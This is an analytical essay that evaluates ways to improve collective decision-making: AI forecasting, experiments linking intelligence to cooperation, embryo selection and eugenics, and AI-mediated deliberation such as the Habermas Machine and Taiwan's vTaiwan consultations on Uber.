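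The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will never forecast geopolitical events much better than trained humans, because too much of the remaining error is due to chance. So far the best AI systems have roughly matched the best people, which is consistent with their prediction. If AI systems become clearly better over the next year or two, the prediction will have been wrong.

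Governments need a harder kind of forecast, one that predicts how a policy would change the outcome. A minister might learn that Iran has a 30 percent chance of declaring itself a nuclear power. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that she would much rather know how that chance changes if she tightens or lifts sanctions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists such conditional forecasts among the main open problems for AI. They are hard to score because only one of the two policies ever happens.

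### Whether anyone acts on a forecast

Good forecasts are useless if officials ignore them, as they largely did before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19. The American intelligence agencies that funded Tetlock's tournament also ran an internal prediction market from 2010 until they closed it in 2020. Human superforecasters are expensive and may need weeks to answer a question, while Alexander's AI forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. If cost kept officials from asking for forecasts, AI removes much of that obstacle.

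Alexander doubts that it was. Politicians already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and he sees no obvious reason why one more expert would change their minds just because it is a machine. He hopes a long run of good predictions might earn AI more trust, which seems plausible but would take years.

Relying on these systems has a further drawback: a minister who only reads a system's forecast misses the benefits of helping to make one. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting lies in doing it, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised.

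Alexander also asked the AI systems about a coordination problem he cares about, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. They put its chances at 1 and 2.2 percent. He decided the question was probably outside their competence and kept his hopes, though he admitted he was doing what he had criticised in others. He may be right about their competence, since nobody has shown that these systems are accurate on such questions. A forecast like this can also affect its own outcome, because if both governments believed it, neither would have much reason to start negotiating.

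## Whether more intelligent people cooperate better

People who believe the same forecast may still fail to act on it together. The only evidence Bostrom and Roache gave that cognitive enhancement would help them cooperate came from prisoner's dilemma experiments. Economists have since tested the link between intelligence and cooperation more carefully and found an effect, but only in some games.

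The early evidence compares universities. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) collected repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1959 to 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, the main American admissions test. But a university's average is a poor guide to the ability of the few students who took part, and students at selective universities differ in other ways, such as family income. Experiments that measure the players' own ability are better evidence. *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* (Anomaly and Jones, 2020) counts four that compared cooperation with a pair's average IQ. The correlation was positive in all four and statistically significant in three.

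### Sorting players by test score

The most informative of these experiments is by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They tested 792 British students, most of whom first took the Raven test, in which people complete visual patterns. In the main treatments, students who scored above the median then came back to play only with each other, and so did those who scored below it. Hardly any of them guessed how the experimenters had sorted them. They played repeated games for 45 minutes, with a new anonymous partner for each game. The prisoner's dilemma had these payoffs for each player:

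| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 48 | 12 |
| **Player defects** | 50 | 25 |

After each round, the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first, but then their cooperation rates diverged. Proto and colleagues also tried other games.

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of another round** | High scorers reached 80 to 90% cooperation, low scorers stayed at about 40% |
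| **Prisoner's dilemma, 50% chance of another round** | Little cooperation in either group, except in one session of high scorers |
| **Stag hunt** | Both groups soon hunted stag and kept doing so |
| **Battle of the sexes** (the players want to match, but each prefers a different match) | Both groups matched about equally often, though high scorers took turns more |
| **Battle of the sexes with a compromise** | High scorers compromised more |

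The high scorers cooperated when it was a good bet but, as the second row shows, mostly stopped when it was a riskier one, so they weren't simply nicer. Suppose a player cooperates until betrayed. If the partner is a defector, the player loses 13 points by getting 12 instead of 25 in the first round. If the partner is willing to cooperate, the player earns more than by defecting from the start. The average gain is 67 points when the chance of another round is 75 percent, but only 21 when it is 50 percent. Trying to cooperate therefore makes sense if at least 16 percent of partners are willing in the first case, and 38 percent in the second.

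That result is a little uncertain because there were only four high-scoring sessions with the 50 percent chance, and one of them differed from the rest. The stag hunt is clearer evidence that the effect of intelligence depends on the game.

### How small mistakes destroy cooperation

Proto and colleagues think that intelligence mainly helps people stick to a strategy. A player who defects against a cooperating partner immediately gains 2 points. But the game lasts another three rounds on average, and if the partner retaliates in all of them, the defector loses 69 points. People with lower intelligence test scores made this mistake more often. It resembles what psychologists call goal neglect, in which someone can state a rule but doesn't apply it.

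Small differences in error rates add up. If each player has a 1 percent chance of defecting by mistake in any round, a cooperating pair has a 94 percent chance of getting through the next three rounds without a defection. If each has a 5 percent chance, that falls to 74 percent. People who have just been betrayed are also warier of their next partner. The stag hunt offers no such temptation to defect, which explains why the two groups did equally well there.

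By the last five games, about 44 percent of low scorers always defected, compared with 4 percent of high scorers. Always defecting earned a low scorer about 29 points a round, while cooperating with partners who cooperated would have earned about 36. Low scorers lost money by defecting, even when they played each other. The incentives already favoured cooperation, so the obstacle was a kind of ignorance.

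This limits what the experiment can tell us about arms races and climate treaties. A foreign ministry has staff and written records to keep it from forgetting its strategy, so if it breaks an agreement, it has probably decided that it gains by doing so. More intelligence might help everyday cooperation between colleagues or neighbours more than it helps cooperation between governments. The students were also playing for about £20 each, and the experimenters had sorted them by intelligence rather than raising it.

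### Mixed groups and visible differences

Most people deal with others of varying ability, so it matters how well mixed groups cooperate. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared mixed groups with groups sorted by intelligence score, using 214 people in Heidelberg. Mixed groups cooperated more overall. In the first 20 games, low scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 22 percent less often than people in mixed groups, while high scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 10 percent more often. After that, the high scorers' advantage disappeared but the low scorers' disadvantage remained. In mixed groups, low scorers seem to have learned from high scorers, who also became less forgiving.

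The players in that experiment didn't know each other's scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024), players saw their own score and roughly what their partner had scored. In the prisoner's dilemma, which 100 people played, seeing the scores made players about 12 percentage points less likely to open with cooperation. The effect was larger when the two scores were further apart. High scorers trusted low scorers less, and the low scorers earned less as a result. In one version of the battle of the sexes, high scorers also insisted more often on the outcome they preferred.

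Enhancing some people might make society more cooperative, but if others could tell who was enhanced, a loss of trust might cancel some of the benefit.

### Numeracy and politics

In these games, players earn more if they understand the situation correctly. In politics, people may care more about staying loyal to their side. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed Americans the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream.

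| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Didn't use it** | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75 percent got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't use it. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the lower recovery rate among users. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number.

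Other participants saw the same numbers presented as crime data from cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Their answers depended on their politics. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their side, and highly numerate people were 45 points more likely. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively. They might accept the obvious answer when they like it and do the division when they don't.

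Others have struggled to reproduce the larger gap among numerate people. The psychologists Ballarini and Sloman reported a failure in 2017, though they were mainly testing a way to reduce bias. A guest post on Kahan's site, Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. That objection is harder to make against Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021). *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* used a large sample and a plan published in advance, and didn't find the effect. Researchers who used immigration data in western Europe found that politics biased people's answers, but not that numerate people were more polarised.

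Numeracy therefore probably doesn't make political bias worse. But there is also little sign here that it removes the bias, as it would need to for enhancement to calm political conflict.

### Intelligent groups

Yang and Sandberg's argument that governments should improve how officials work together rests largely on research by the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues. In 2010 they gave 192 small groups a range of tasks, such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and dividing up limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on the parts of an IQ test. A group's general score correlated at only 0.15 with its members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of its cleverest member, but at 0.26 with the members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

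Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson objected in 2017 that the statistical evidence for a general factor was weak. For example, if a few groups made little effort on every task, their low scores would make the tasks look related. Woolley and two colleagues replied that such problems couldn't realistically produce the pattern they had found. In 2021 a team that included Woolley pooled 22 studies, with more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups, and again found a general factor. How group members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did.

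Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta got a very different result in 2017. In their experiments, members' own IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups. The pooled data make it likely that some groups are generally better than others, but how much of this is due to clever members is unsettled. Most of the tasks gave everyone in the group the same goal, so the results are better evidence about how groups combine knowledge than about how they resolve conflicts of interest.

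### Would enhancement make the world safer?

Anomaly and Jones argue that a person's intelligence also benefits other people, much as each new telephone makes the others more useful. They cite the cooperation experiments, along with evidence that people with higher IQs are more patient and are better-informed voters. Countries with higher average test scores also tend to have less corruption and more market-oriented policies. This is weak evidence for their argument, because well-run countries can afford better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores.

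If Anomaly and Jones are right, enhancement is itself a free-rider problem, because parents would pay the whole cost of a benefit they share with strangers. Anomaly and Jones trust neither individual choice nor state power to solve this, and hope social norms will encourage parents to make choices that benefit society.

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry about the harm that clever people can do. They argued in 2008 that it is generally easier to harm people than to help them, and that advancing knowledge lets smaller and smaller groups cause enormous harm. Suppose 10,000 people know how to make a deadly engineered virus, and each has a one in ten million chance of releasing it in a given year. The yearly risk of a release is about 0.1 percent, and it rises to nearly 10 percent if a million people know how. A rise in average cooperation wouldn't help much, since a single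 person could still release the virus.

Persson and Savulescu think our moral instincts evolved in small groups and leave us caring too little about strangers and future generations. They conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, meaning treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair. But nobody knows how to produce these changes reliably. In some experiments, the hormone oxytocin made people more generous mainly towards their own group, whereas Persson and Savulescu want people to care more about strangers. The people most likely to release a virus would also be the least likely to volunteer for treatment.

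John Harris, a British philosopher, replied in 2011 that such moral enhancement would threaten the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value. He also thinks morality depends on reasoning, and that strong feelings such as aversion to violence can mislead, because violence is sometimes necessary to protect someone. He would rather rely on education and better thinking. Persson and Savulescu answer that naturally kind people are no less free than others, and that a treatment that made someone else equally kind wouldn't reduce that person's freedom.

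Harris is right that a crude treatment could do harm, but his defence of freedom seems weak when one person's choice could kill millions. Societies already restrict who can buy explosives, and controlling dangerous materials in this way may be more practical than either kind of enhancement.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt applies the question to the danger that AI systems much more capable than people might kill everyone. The writer works on human intelligence amplification, which means greatly increasing people's intelligence, and expects it to reduce that danger because causing a disaster takes less understanding than preventing one, so new ideas should help the defenders more. This would matter most for problems that people have only one chance to solve. Smarter AI researchers might also see the danger sooner and find it harder to ignore warnings from people who are clearly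 cleverer than them.

tsvibt adds a "reversal test". Few people think that making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger, and it would be a strange coincidence if present intelligence were exactly the safest level. The test is useful against mere attachment to the status quo, but it has a gap. Laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a sudden change in either direction could be dangerous.

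The same writer later collected the opposing arguments. Many very clever people already build more powerful AI, which pays better than making it safe and is easier to divide among many researchers. Regulation may depend more on public attention and political will than on brilliant ideas. Enhancement could also make people more capable without making them wiser, like a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. These objections have some evidence, because we can observe where talented people work now, while the hope that much smarter people would choose differently is harder to test.

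### How much embryo selection could achieve

Most current ways of enhancing healthy adults are disappointing. In a 2023 experiment, 40 people tried to pack the most valuable set of items into an imaginary knapsack, with and without stimulant drugs. The drugs made them work harder but less efficiently, and their results didn't improve. Brain implants let some paralysed people control computers, but no implant is known to raise a healthy person's general intelligence.

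Embryo selection is further along. Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produce several embryos. A laboratory can read DNA from a few cells of each one and add up thousands of tiny genetic effects into a score that predicts a trait. If the couple choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos, they can expect a gain in IQ of about

1.54 × 0.3 × 15 × 0.71 ≈ 5 points.

| Factor | Meaning |
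|---|---|
| **1.54** | How far the best of ten random draws is above the average, in standard deviations |
| **0.3** | The correlation between the genetic score and IQ |
| **15** | The standard deviation of IQ, in points |
| **0.71** | Embryos from the same parents have only half the genetic variance of the population, and the square root of a half is 0.71 |

The gain is relative to choosing one of the same couple's embryos at random. With five embryos, it falls to 3.7 points. If the best of ten doesn't lead to a birth and the couple use the second best, the gain is 3.2 points.

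The correlation of 0.3 is reasonable, perhaps slightly low. Scores in academic studies have typically explained 5 to 11 percent of the variation in intelligence test results, or correlations of 0.22 to 0.33. The American company Herasight reported a correlation somewhat above 0.4 in 2025, which would raise the gain to about 6.6 points. Some scores correlate with intelligence partly because parents who pass on favourable genes also provide better homes. That part of the correlation doesn't help in choosing between embryos with the same parents, so researchers need to test the scores by comparing siblings. Most scores also come from studies of people with European ancestry and work much less well for everyone else.

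Five points is an average, and siblings often differ by more than that, so the chosen child would have a higher IQ than an unselected brother or sister only about 62 percent of the time. Genes associated with doing well at school also slightly raise the risk of bipolar disorder, so parents who select for them may also raise their child's risk of the disorder.

Parents can already buy this service. In 2025, Nucleus Genomics, another American company, began offering embryo analysis that includes predicted IQ, for about $6,000. Herasight has charged up to $50,000. American federal law doesn't forbid it. British clinics aren't allowed to choose embryos this way, but some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to an American company. The main American association of medical geneticists has advised clinics not to offer such scores yet.

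If scientists could turn skin cells into eggs, a couple might choose among a thousand embryos instead of ten. With equally accurate predictions, having a hundred times as many embryos would only double the gain, to about 10 points. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in the laboratory could in theory produce much larger gains. In 2025 researchers in Oregon made human eggs using skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

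### Twenty years is a long time

A child whose parents choose an embryo in 2027 will be about 20 in 2048, and most people who negotiate treaties or run laboratories are much older than that. If AI continues to advance quickly, the problems the child was meant to help solve may be over, for better or worse, before the child leaves school. tsvibt thinks there may still be time, because truly dangerous AI could take longer than many people expect. The delay matters less for slower problems such as rising seas, against which the Dutch Delta Works were worth building even though they took more than forty years.

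A bigger difficulty is that IVF accounts for only about 2.6 percent of American births. If every one of those children gained 5 IQ points, the average for all newborns would rise by 0.13 points. Supporters often care more about the number of exceptional people, which a small rise in the average affects more. If all children gained 5 points, the share with an IQ above 145 would nearly triple, from 0.13 to 0.38 percent. But if only IVF children gained them, the number above 145 would rise by only about 5 percent.

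Even raising everyone's IQ by five points would have a modest effect on ordinary cooperation. Five points is a third of a standard deviation, or very roughly 70 SAT points. If Jones's comparison of universities reflects cause and effect, a gain of that size would make people cooperate about 3 to 6 percent more often.

Iodised salt is a better investment than embryo selection. Even if iodine deficiency causes only half of the IQ gap that Bostrom and Roache reported, preventing it would raise a child's IQ by more than choosing among ten embryos would, and it costs a few cents a year. A salt programme can also reach a whole country at once, though children born now would still take twenty years to grow up.

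### Unequal access and the history of eugenics

A cycle of IVF in the United States often costs more than $15,000 before any genetic analysis, so rich families would benefit first. They already give their children better schools and useful contacts, and a genetic advantage would add to these and pass to the next generation. Unequal access would also weaken the argument that enhancement helps everyone. In the study by Lambrecht and colleagues, high scorers became less cooperative when they knew that a partner had scored lower, and a visibly enhanced elite might do the same.

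Public funding could reduce the inequality. Israel, for example, already pays for most of its citizens' IVF treatment. But a government that pays for enhancement has to decide which traits to pay for, and governments have made terrible choices of this kind before.

The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock by influencing who has children. In the twentieth century, American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them poor, disabled or from minorities. The Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927, in the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman whom Virginia had classified as feeble-minded. She had become pregnant after a rape, and later evidence suggests she had normal intelligence. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and later murdered many disabled people.

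Supporters of embryo selection reply that parents now choose freely and nobody is sterilised, which is a major moral difference. But besides using coercion, eugenicists were far too sure of their science and treated some people's lives as a burden on society. Companies can repeat the mistake of overconfidence by overselling weak predictions, and disabled people have good reason to worry that their lives will be seen as a burden.

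The argument from social benefit is also closer to the old eugenics than the argument from parental choice is. Other people have little reason to interfere when parents choose an embryo for their child's sake, but if the purpose is to make society more cooperative, parents who refuse are free riders and their neighbours have a reason to pressure them. Anomaly and Jones want norms rather than laws, but norms can be coercive too. Anomaly later went to work for Herasight, so he now has a financial interest in the question.

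## AI mediators in public deliberation

A town council could try an AI mediator this year, whereas embryo selection would take at least twenty years to affect public life. The best-tested mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from free and reasoned public debate.

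### How the Habermas Machine works

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which participants, usually in groups of up to five, answer a question such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16, without ever talking to each other directly. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

1. Each participant writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
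2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model uses each participant's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the leading drafts. The participants then rank these themselves, which decides the winner.
5. The participants criticise the winning statement in writing. The system uses their criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
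6. Finally, each participant chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The system therefore holds a simulated election before any person votes. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that this election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. They also found that a small, older model trained on real participants' rankings predicted preferences better than a much larger general-purpose model.

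The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs and counts how many people prefer each one. A draft that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule then compares chains of victories by the narrowest win in each chain.

The choice of rule can change the result. Suppose the second model predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly each of five people would agree with each of two drafts.

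| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dev | Eve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft A** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| **Draft B** | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.0 |

Under the Schulze method, draft A wins by three votes to two, although Dev and Eve strongly dislike it. Draft B has a higher average, and its lowest rating is a 4, compared with a 1 for draft A. In 2022 the DeepMind team tested an earlier system with one rule that maximised average agreement and another based only on the most dissatisfied person's agreement.

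The researchers switched to rankings because the strength of different people's feelings is hard to compare, and a rule based on strength rewards exaggeration. If Ann, Ben and Cat pretended to hate draft B and rated it 1, its average would fall to 2.4 and draft A would win. Rankings remove the incentive to exaggerate, but they also don't show how much Dev and Eve mind losing.

### What the experiments found

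Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the AI mediator on 5,734 people in Britain. One experiment compared it with human mediators in about 75 groups of six. Participants preferred the AI's first statement 56 percent of the time, according to a Guardian report reprinted in the Taipei Times (2024). They also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

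If people had liked both kinds of statement equally, the figure would have been 50 percent, so this is a small advantage. The competition was also fairly weak. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* reports that each human mediator was a randomly chosen member of the group. The experiment therefore shows that the AI writes slightly better group statements than an ordinary member of the public, but not that it can beat a professional mediator. The AI was also faster, taking seconds where people took several minutes.

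Other experiments measured whether people's views moved closer together. After the full procedure, agreement within groups had risen by an average of 8 percentage points, equivalent to an evenly divided group of 100 people becoming split 54 to 46 after four switched sides.

This shift may not be due to the AI. Participants also moved towards the majority view in groups that had preferred the human's statement to the AI's. When people only read each other's opinions, without a mediator's statement, their views didn't change significantly. People seem to respond to a good summary of what the group thinks, whoever writes it, and AI makes such summaries much cheaper to produce.

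The researchers tested whether the system brings people together by ignoring the minority. They converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close each group statement was to the opinions on either side. The minority's opinions had about as much influence on the first statement as its share of the group, and more on the version revised after the criticisms. A plausible explanation, reported by Data Phoenix, is that people in the minority find more to criticise in the first statement, so the revision responds mainly to them. The researchers also found no link between a statement's slant and the direction in which participants changed their minds.

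The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly in which 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, discussed topics ranging from Brexit to universal childcare. The main results held up, but separate groups moved in the same direction only on certain topics. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Michael Henry Tessler, asked about polarised subjects such as Brexit, said deeply entrenched issues had remained largely unaffected.

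This limit is important because societies most need help with entrenched issues. The researchers had also removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, so the experiments probably left out some of the most bitter disputes. The outcomes also had no practical consequences, so participants could accept a compromise on taxes without having to pay any as a result.

### Participation, equality and deliberation

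The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to achieve three things at once: including as many people as possible, giving everyone equal influence, and having people think carefully about the issue. An election includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but voters needn't think for long. A citizens' assembly gives a few hundred people time and an equal say, but leaves out everyone else. Even when careful consultation works, it can be slow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe how American patients, doctors and advocates spent twenty years working out a fairer system together for allocating donated kidneys.

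AI mediators might help most by letting more people take part in a deliberation. A human mediator can combine five opinions but not a thousand, while the amount of text the best language models can process at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. However, a statement meant to please a thousand people may be too bland to be useful, and nobody could easily check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions in it.

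The proposed remedy is to work in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table. It would then combine those statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten resulting statements into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

Working in stages can let a minority decide the outcome, as can happen with the drawing of electoral districts. If the majority prevails at each stage, a view needs only six of the ten people at a table, six of the ten tables in a cluster and six of the ten clusters, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people in the right places could decide the outcome for all 1,000. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, but it becomes a real risk if the tables follow neighbourhoods or political parties, as they easily might in practice.

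A faster mediator also doesn't save the participants any time. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives that deliberate for people, points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. At 15 minutes each, a thousand residents would spend 250 hours on one question. Sending an AI representative would save most of that time, but people who send one miss the chance to learn something and change their minds.

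Participants have equal influence only if the second model predicts everyone's preferences equally well. If it wrongly predicts the preferences of people who write in dialect or struggle to express themselves, their simulated votes go to the wrong drafts. People over 65 were underrepresented in its training data. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest showing participants the model's predictions so they can correct them, which would be better than asking participants to trust the model.

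The Habermas Machine did least to improve the quality of people's thinking, because its designers deliberately didn't address whether opinions were well informed. At the event where he discussed Brexit, Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative". Tessler, Evans and colleagues think AI could brief participants on the facts or help them express their views, but they acknowledge that a persuasive personal assistant could also manipulate people.

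### Agreeing on a text without understanding each other

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, goes further in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, arguing that people who write to a machine in isolation aren't deliberating. In his view, people come to understand what others value through the friction of arguing face to face, and the experiments never measured whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. The experiments may only have produced wording that both sides could tolerate.

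Surveys after the sessions provide a partial answer. Participants often reported that they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never felt pressured to adopt one. But people can learn what their opponents think without coming to trust them. Melanie Garson, a conflict-resolution expert at University College London, told the Guardian that the system gives people no chance to explain their feelings and so develop empathy. This matters less for a council that needs to know which of two bus routes residents would accept than for neighbours in a long feud, who will have to live with each other after they sign the text.

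In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase each message. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents express their views, but neither changed their position on the policy. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, changed opinions without any contact between people. No AI mediator has yet been shown both to change people's opinions and to improve their conversations.

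### Who decides what counts as success

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Nicolás Palomo Hernández objects that the designers made political choices and presented them as neutral. Palomo Hernández notes that a language model wrote the questions from examples the designers had supplied, such as whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further" increase taxes on corporations. The designers then removed questions they considered too inflammatory. Above all, the procedure always ends with a group statement, so a group can't conclude that its members want incompatible things.

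Some of these criticisms are easier to address than others. Palomo Hernández accepts that a council could let residents choose the questions. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also suggest that a statement could record where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which might be more useful to a politician than a vague compromise. But even with a better language model, someone still has to decide whether to favour the statement with the most votes or the one that the least satisfied person can accept. An economic planner faces the same kind of choice.

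Habermas disliked the project. In April 2025 he told the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and that his name was apparently being used for promotion. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project, according to the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025). The philosophical disagreement is about the role of consensus. The designers took Habermas to mean that reasonable people will eventually agree under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández reads him as saying only that people must be open to agreement for a discussion to be more than a power struggle, and as expecting many discussions to end without agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar criticism from the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom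 to reason together.

These objections count more against the system's name than against its usefulness, since a tool that finds acceptable wording can be worth having even if Habermas would not call the process deliberation. It matters more whether anyone acts on the wording, which the DeepMind experiments couldn't test because no government had promised to do anything with the results.

### Polis and the Uber dispute in Taiwan

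Polis, an older system, has been through that test. It is an online platform where people post short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. They can't reply to each other, which removes most opportunities for personal abuse. The software groups people who vote alike and shows them a map of the groups, along with the statements that have support in all of them.

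Support across groups is different from overall popularity. Suppose 80 participants form one group and 20 form another.

| | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Agree overall | Shares multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement 1** | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| **Statement 2** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |

Statement 1 is slightly more popular, but the small group mostly rejects it. One of Polis's measures multiplies the shares in this way, so a statement scores well only if every group supports it. Participants who want their statements to rank highly therefore have a reason to write something their opponents can accept.

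The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where taxi drivers were protesting against Uber. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* describes how the government worked with g0v, a network of civic-minded programmers. The network had set up vTaiwan, a project for drafting rules with the public, and in 2015 it opened a discussion about Uber. Audrey Tang, who helped to run it and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalled thousands of participants, including Uber drivers, taxi drivers and people who drove for neither side. By the fourth week they had produced a coherent agenda, according to notes collected by the blogger nishio, and one statement had 95 percent support across all groups. It urged the government to use the dispute to make taxi companies raise their standards.

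Tang said in remarks published by PDIS, the office Tang ran as minister, that vTaiwan had resolved the Uber issue. Later events make this hard to accept without qualification.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| **November 2015** | A court ruled that the transport ministry could not ban Uber outright |
| **August 2016** | The government announced that it might order Uber to leave |
| **December 2016** | The legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger services to NT$25 million (about $780,000) |
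| **2019** | The transport ministry proposed a rule that Uber saw as pushing it to become a taxi dispatcher |

The ministry had argued in court that Uber was carrying passengers while registered as a different kind of business (FPRI, *Uber's Taiwan Trauma*, 2017). A year after the consultation, Taiwan threatened to expel Uber (Toh, *Taiwan Says It May Order Uber to Exit the Market*, 2016). The new maximum fine was more than 160 times the old one, and Uber called it the highest of its kind in the world (Fortune, *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan*, 2016). Uber insisted in *Service Continues* that it had no plans to become a taxi operator, but it later moved its Taiwanese business to licensed taxis.

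The consultation still had some influence. Participants had broadly wanted cars that carry paying passengers to be registered and insured, so heavy fines for unregistered services were partly in line with their views. Taiwan also created a new category of taxi that passengers could book through an app. But the participants had found common ground on service standards. Whether Uber could compete without following the taxi companies' rules had more money at stake, and the ministry, the courts and the legislature settled it by ordinary political and legal means.

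In 2016 vTaiwan participants also agreed on safeguards for selling alcohol online. The government drafted a bill, but online sales were still banned years later. No law required officials or legislators to follow vTaiwan's results, and they were most likely to do so when they had already wanted advice.

### Recent trials in local government

Local governments have since begun to test newer tools. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to propose and vote on ideas for the area's next 25 years. They cast more than a million votes, and an AI tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw sorted and summarised the results. Participation was high for a small city, but agreement was much easier to reach because people could endorse as many ideas as they liked without deciding which ones to pay for.

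The British think tank Demos and its partners are spending €1 million on Waves, which combines mass consultation with small-group discussion. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the first trial, in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Demos then chose 41 of them to reflect the borough's population, and this group discussed the subject in three online sessions.

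Demos wanted to know whether groups could manage without a trained facilitator, since paying one for every table limits how far such discussions can grow. In part of each session, participants ran the discussion themselves while the software prompted anyone who hadn't spoken. Across the sessions, 83 to 93 percent agreed that they had opportunities to share their ideas. But some groups sat in silence at first, quieter members often stayed quiet, and several people thought that even 10 to 15 minutes was too long. The organiser concluded that it was still unclear whether groups could do without human facilitators.

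The Camden figures are less informative than they look. All 41 participants came from the small share of residents who had already chosen to take part, and people who enjoy consultations probably give them better ratings. The researchers asked how the sessions felt, and the answers are weak evidence of whether the residents' proposals were better than those from an ordinary council survey. Later phases will take the ideas back to the wider public, but the council will still decide what to spend on care. Stanford University's discussion platform provides somewhat better evidence for automated facilitation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which participants rated sessions with an automated moderator about as highly as sessions with a human one.

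Companies have also consulted the public about AI itself. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for people to help decide how its systems should behave. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed the results in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* and found that the teams shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They recommended trying other forms of participation, perhaps organised from outside the industry. An outside organiser would be freer to ask questions a company might prefer to avoid, but would have even less power to make the company act on the answers.

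### Which obstacles a mediator can remove

AI mediators mainly reduce ignorance about what other people want. Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that governments and local bodies often fail to reflect people's interests simply because they don't know the range of views. This must sometimes be true. American state legislators, for example, wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about disaster relief than prevention, and a cheap consultation might have corrected them.

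An article republished by The Living Library accepts that politicians misjudge what the public wants. But it argues that hearing from more people will change little if politicians have no incentive to respond, and may even make an unresponsive government look legitimate. The Uber case fits this warning only partly, since Taiwanese officials did listen. They also had to deal with a company and an industry whose incomes depended on the outcome.

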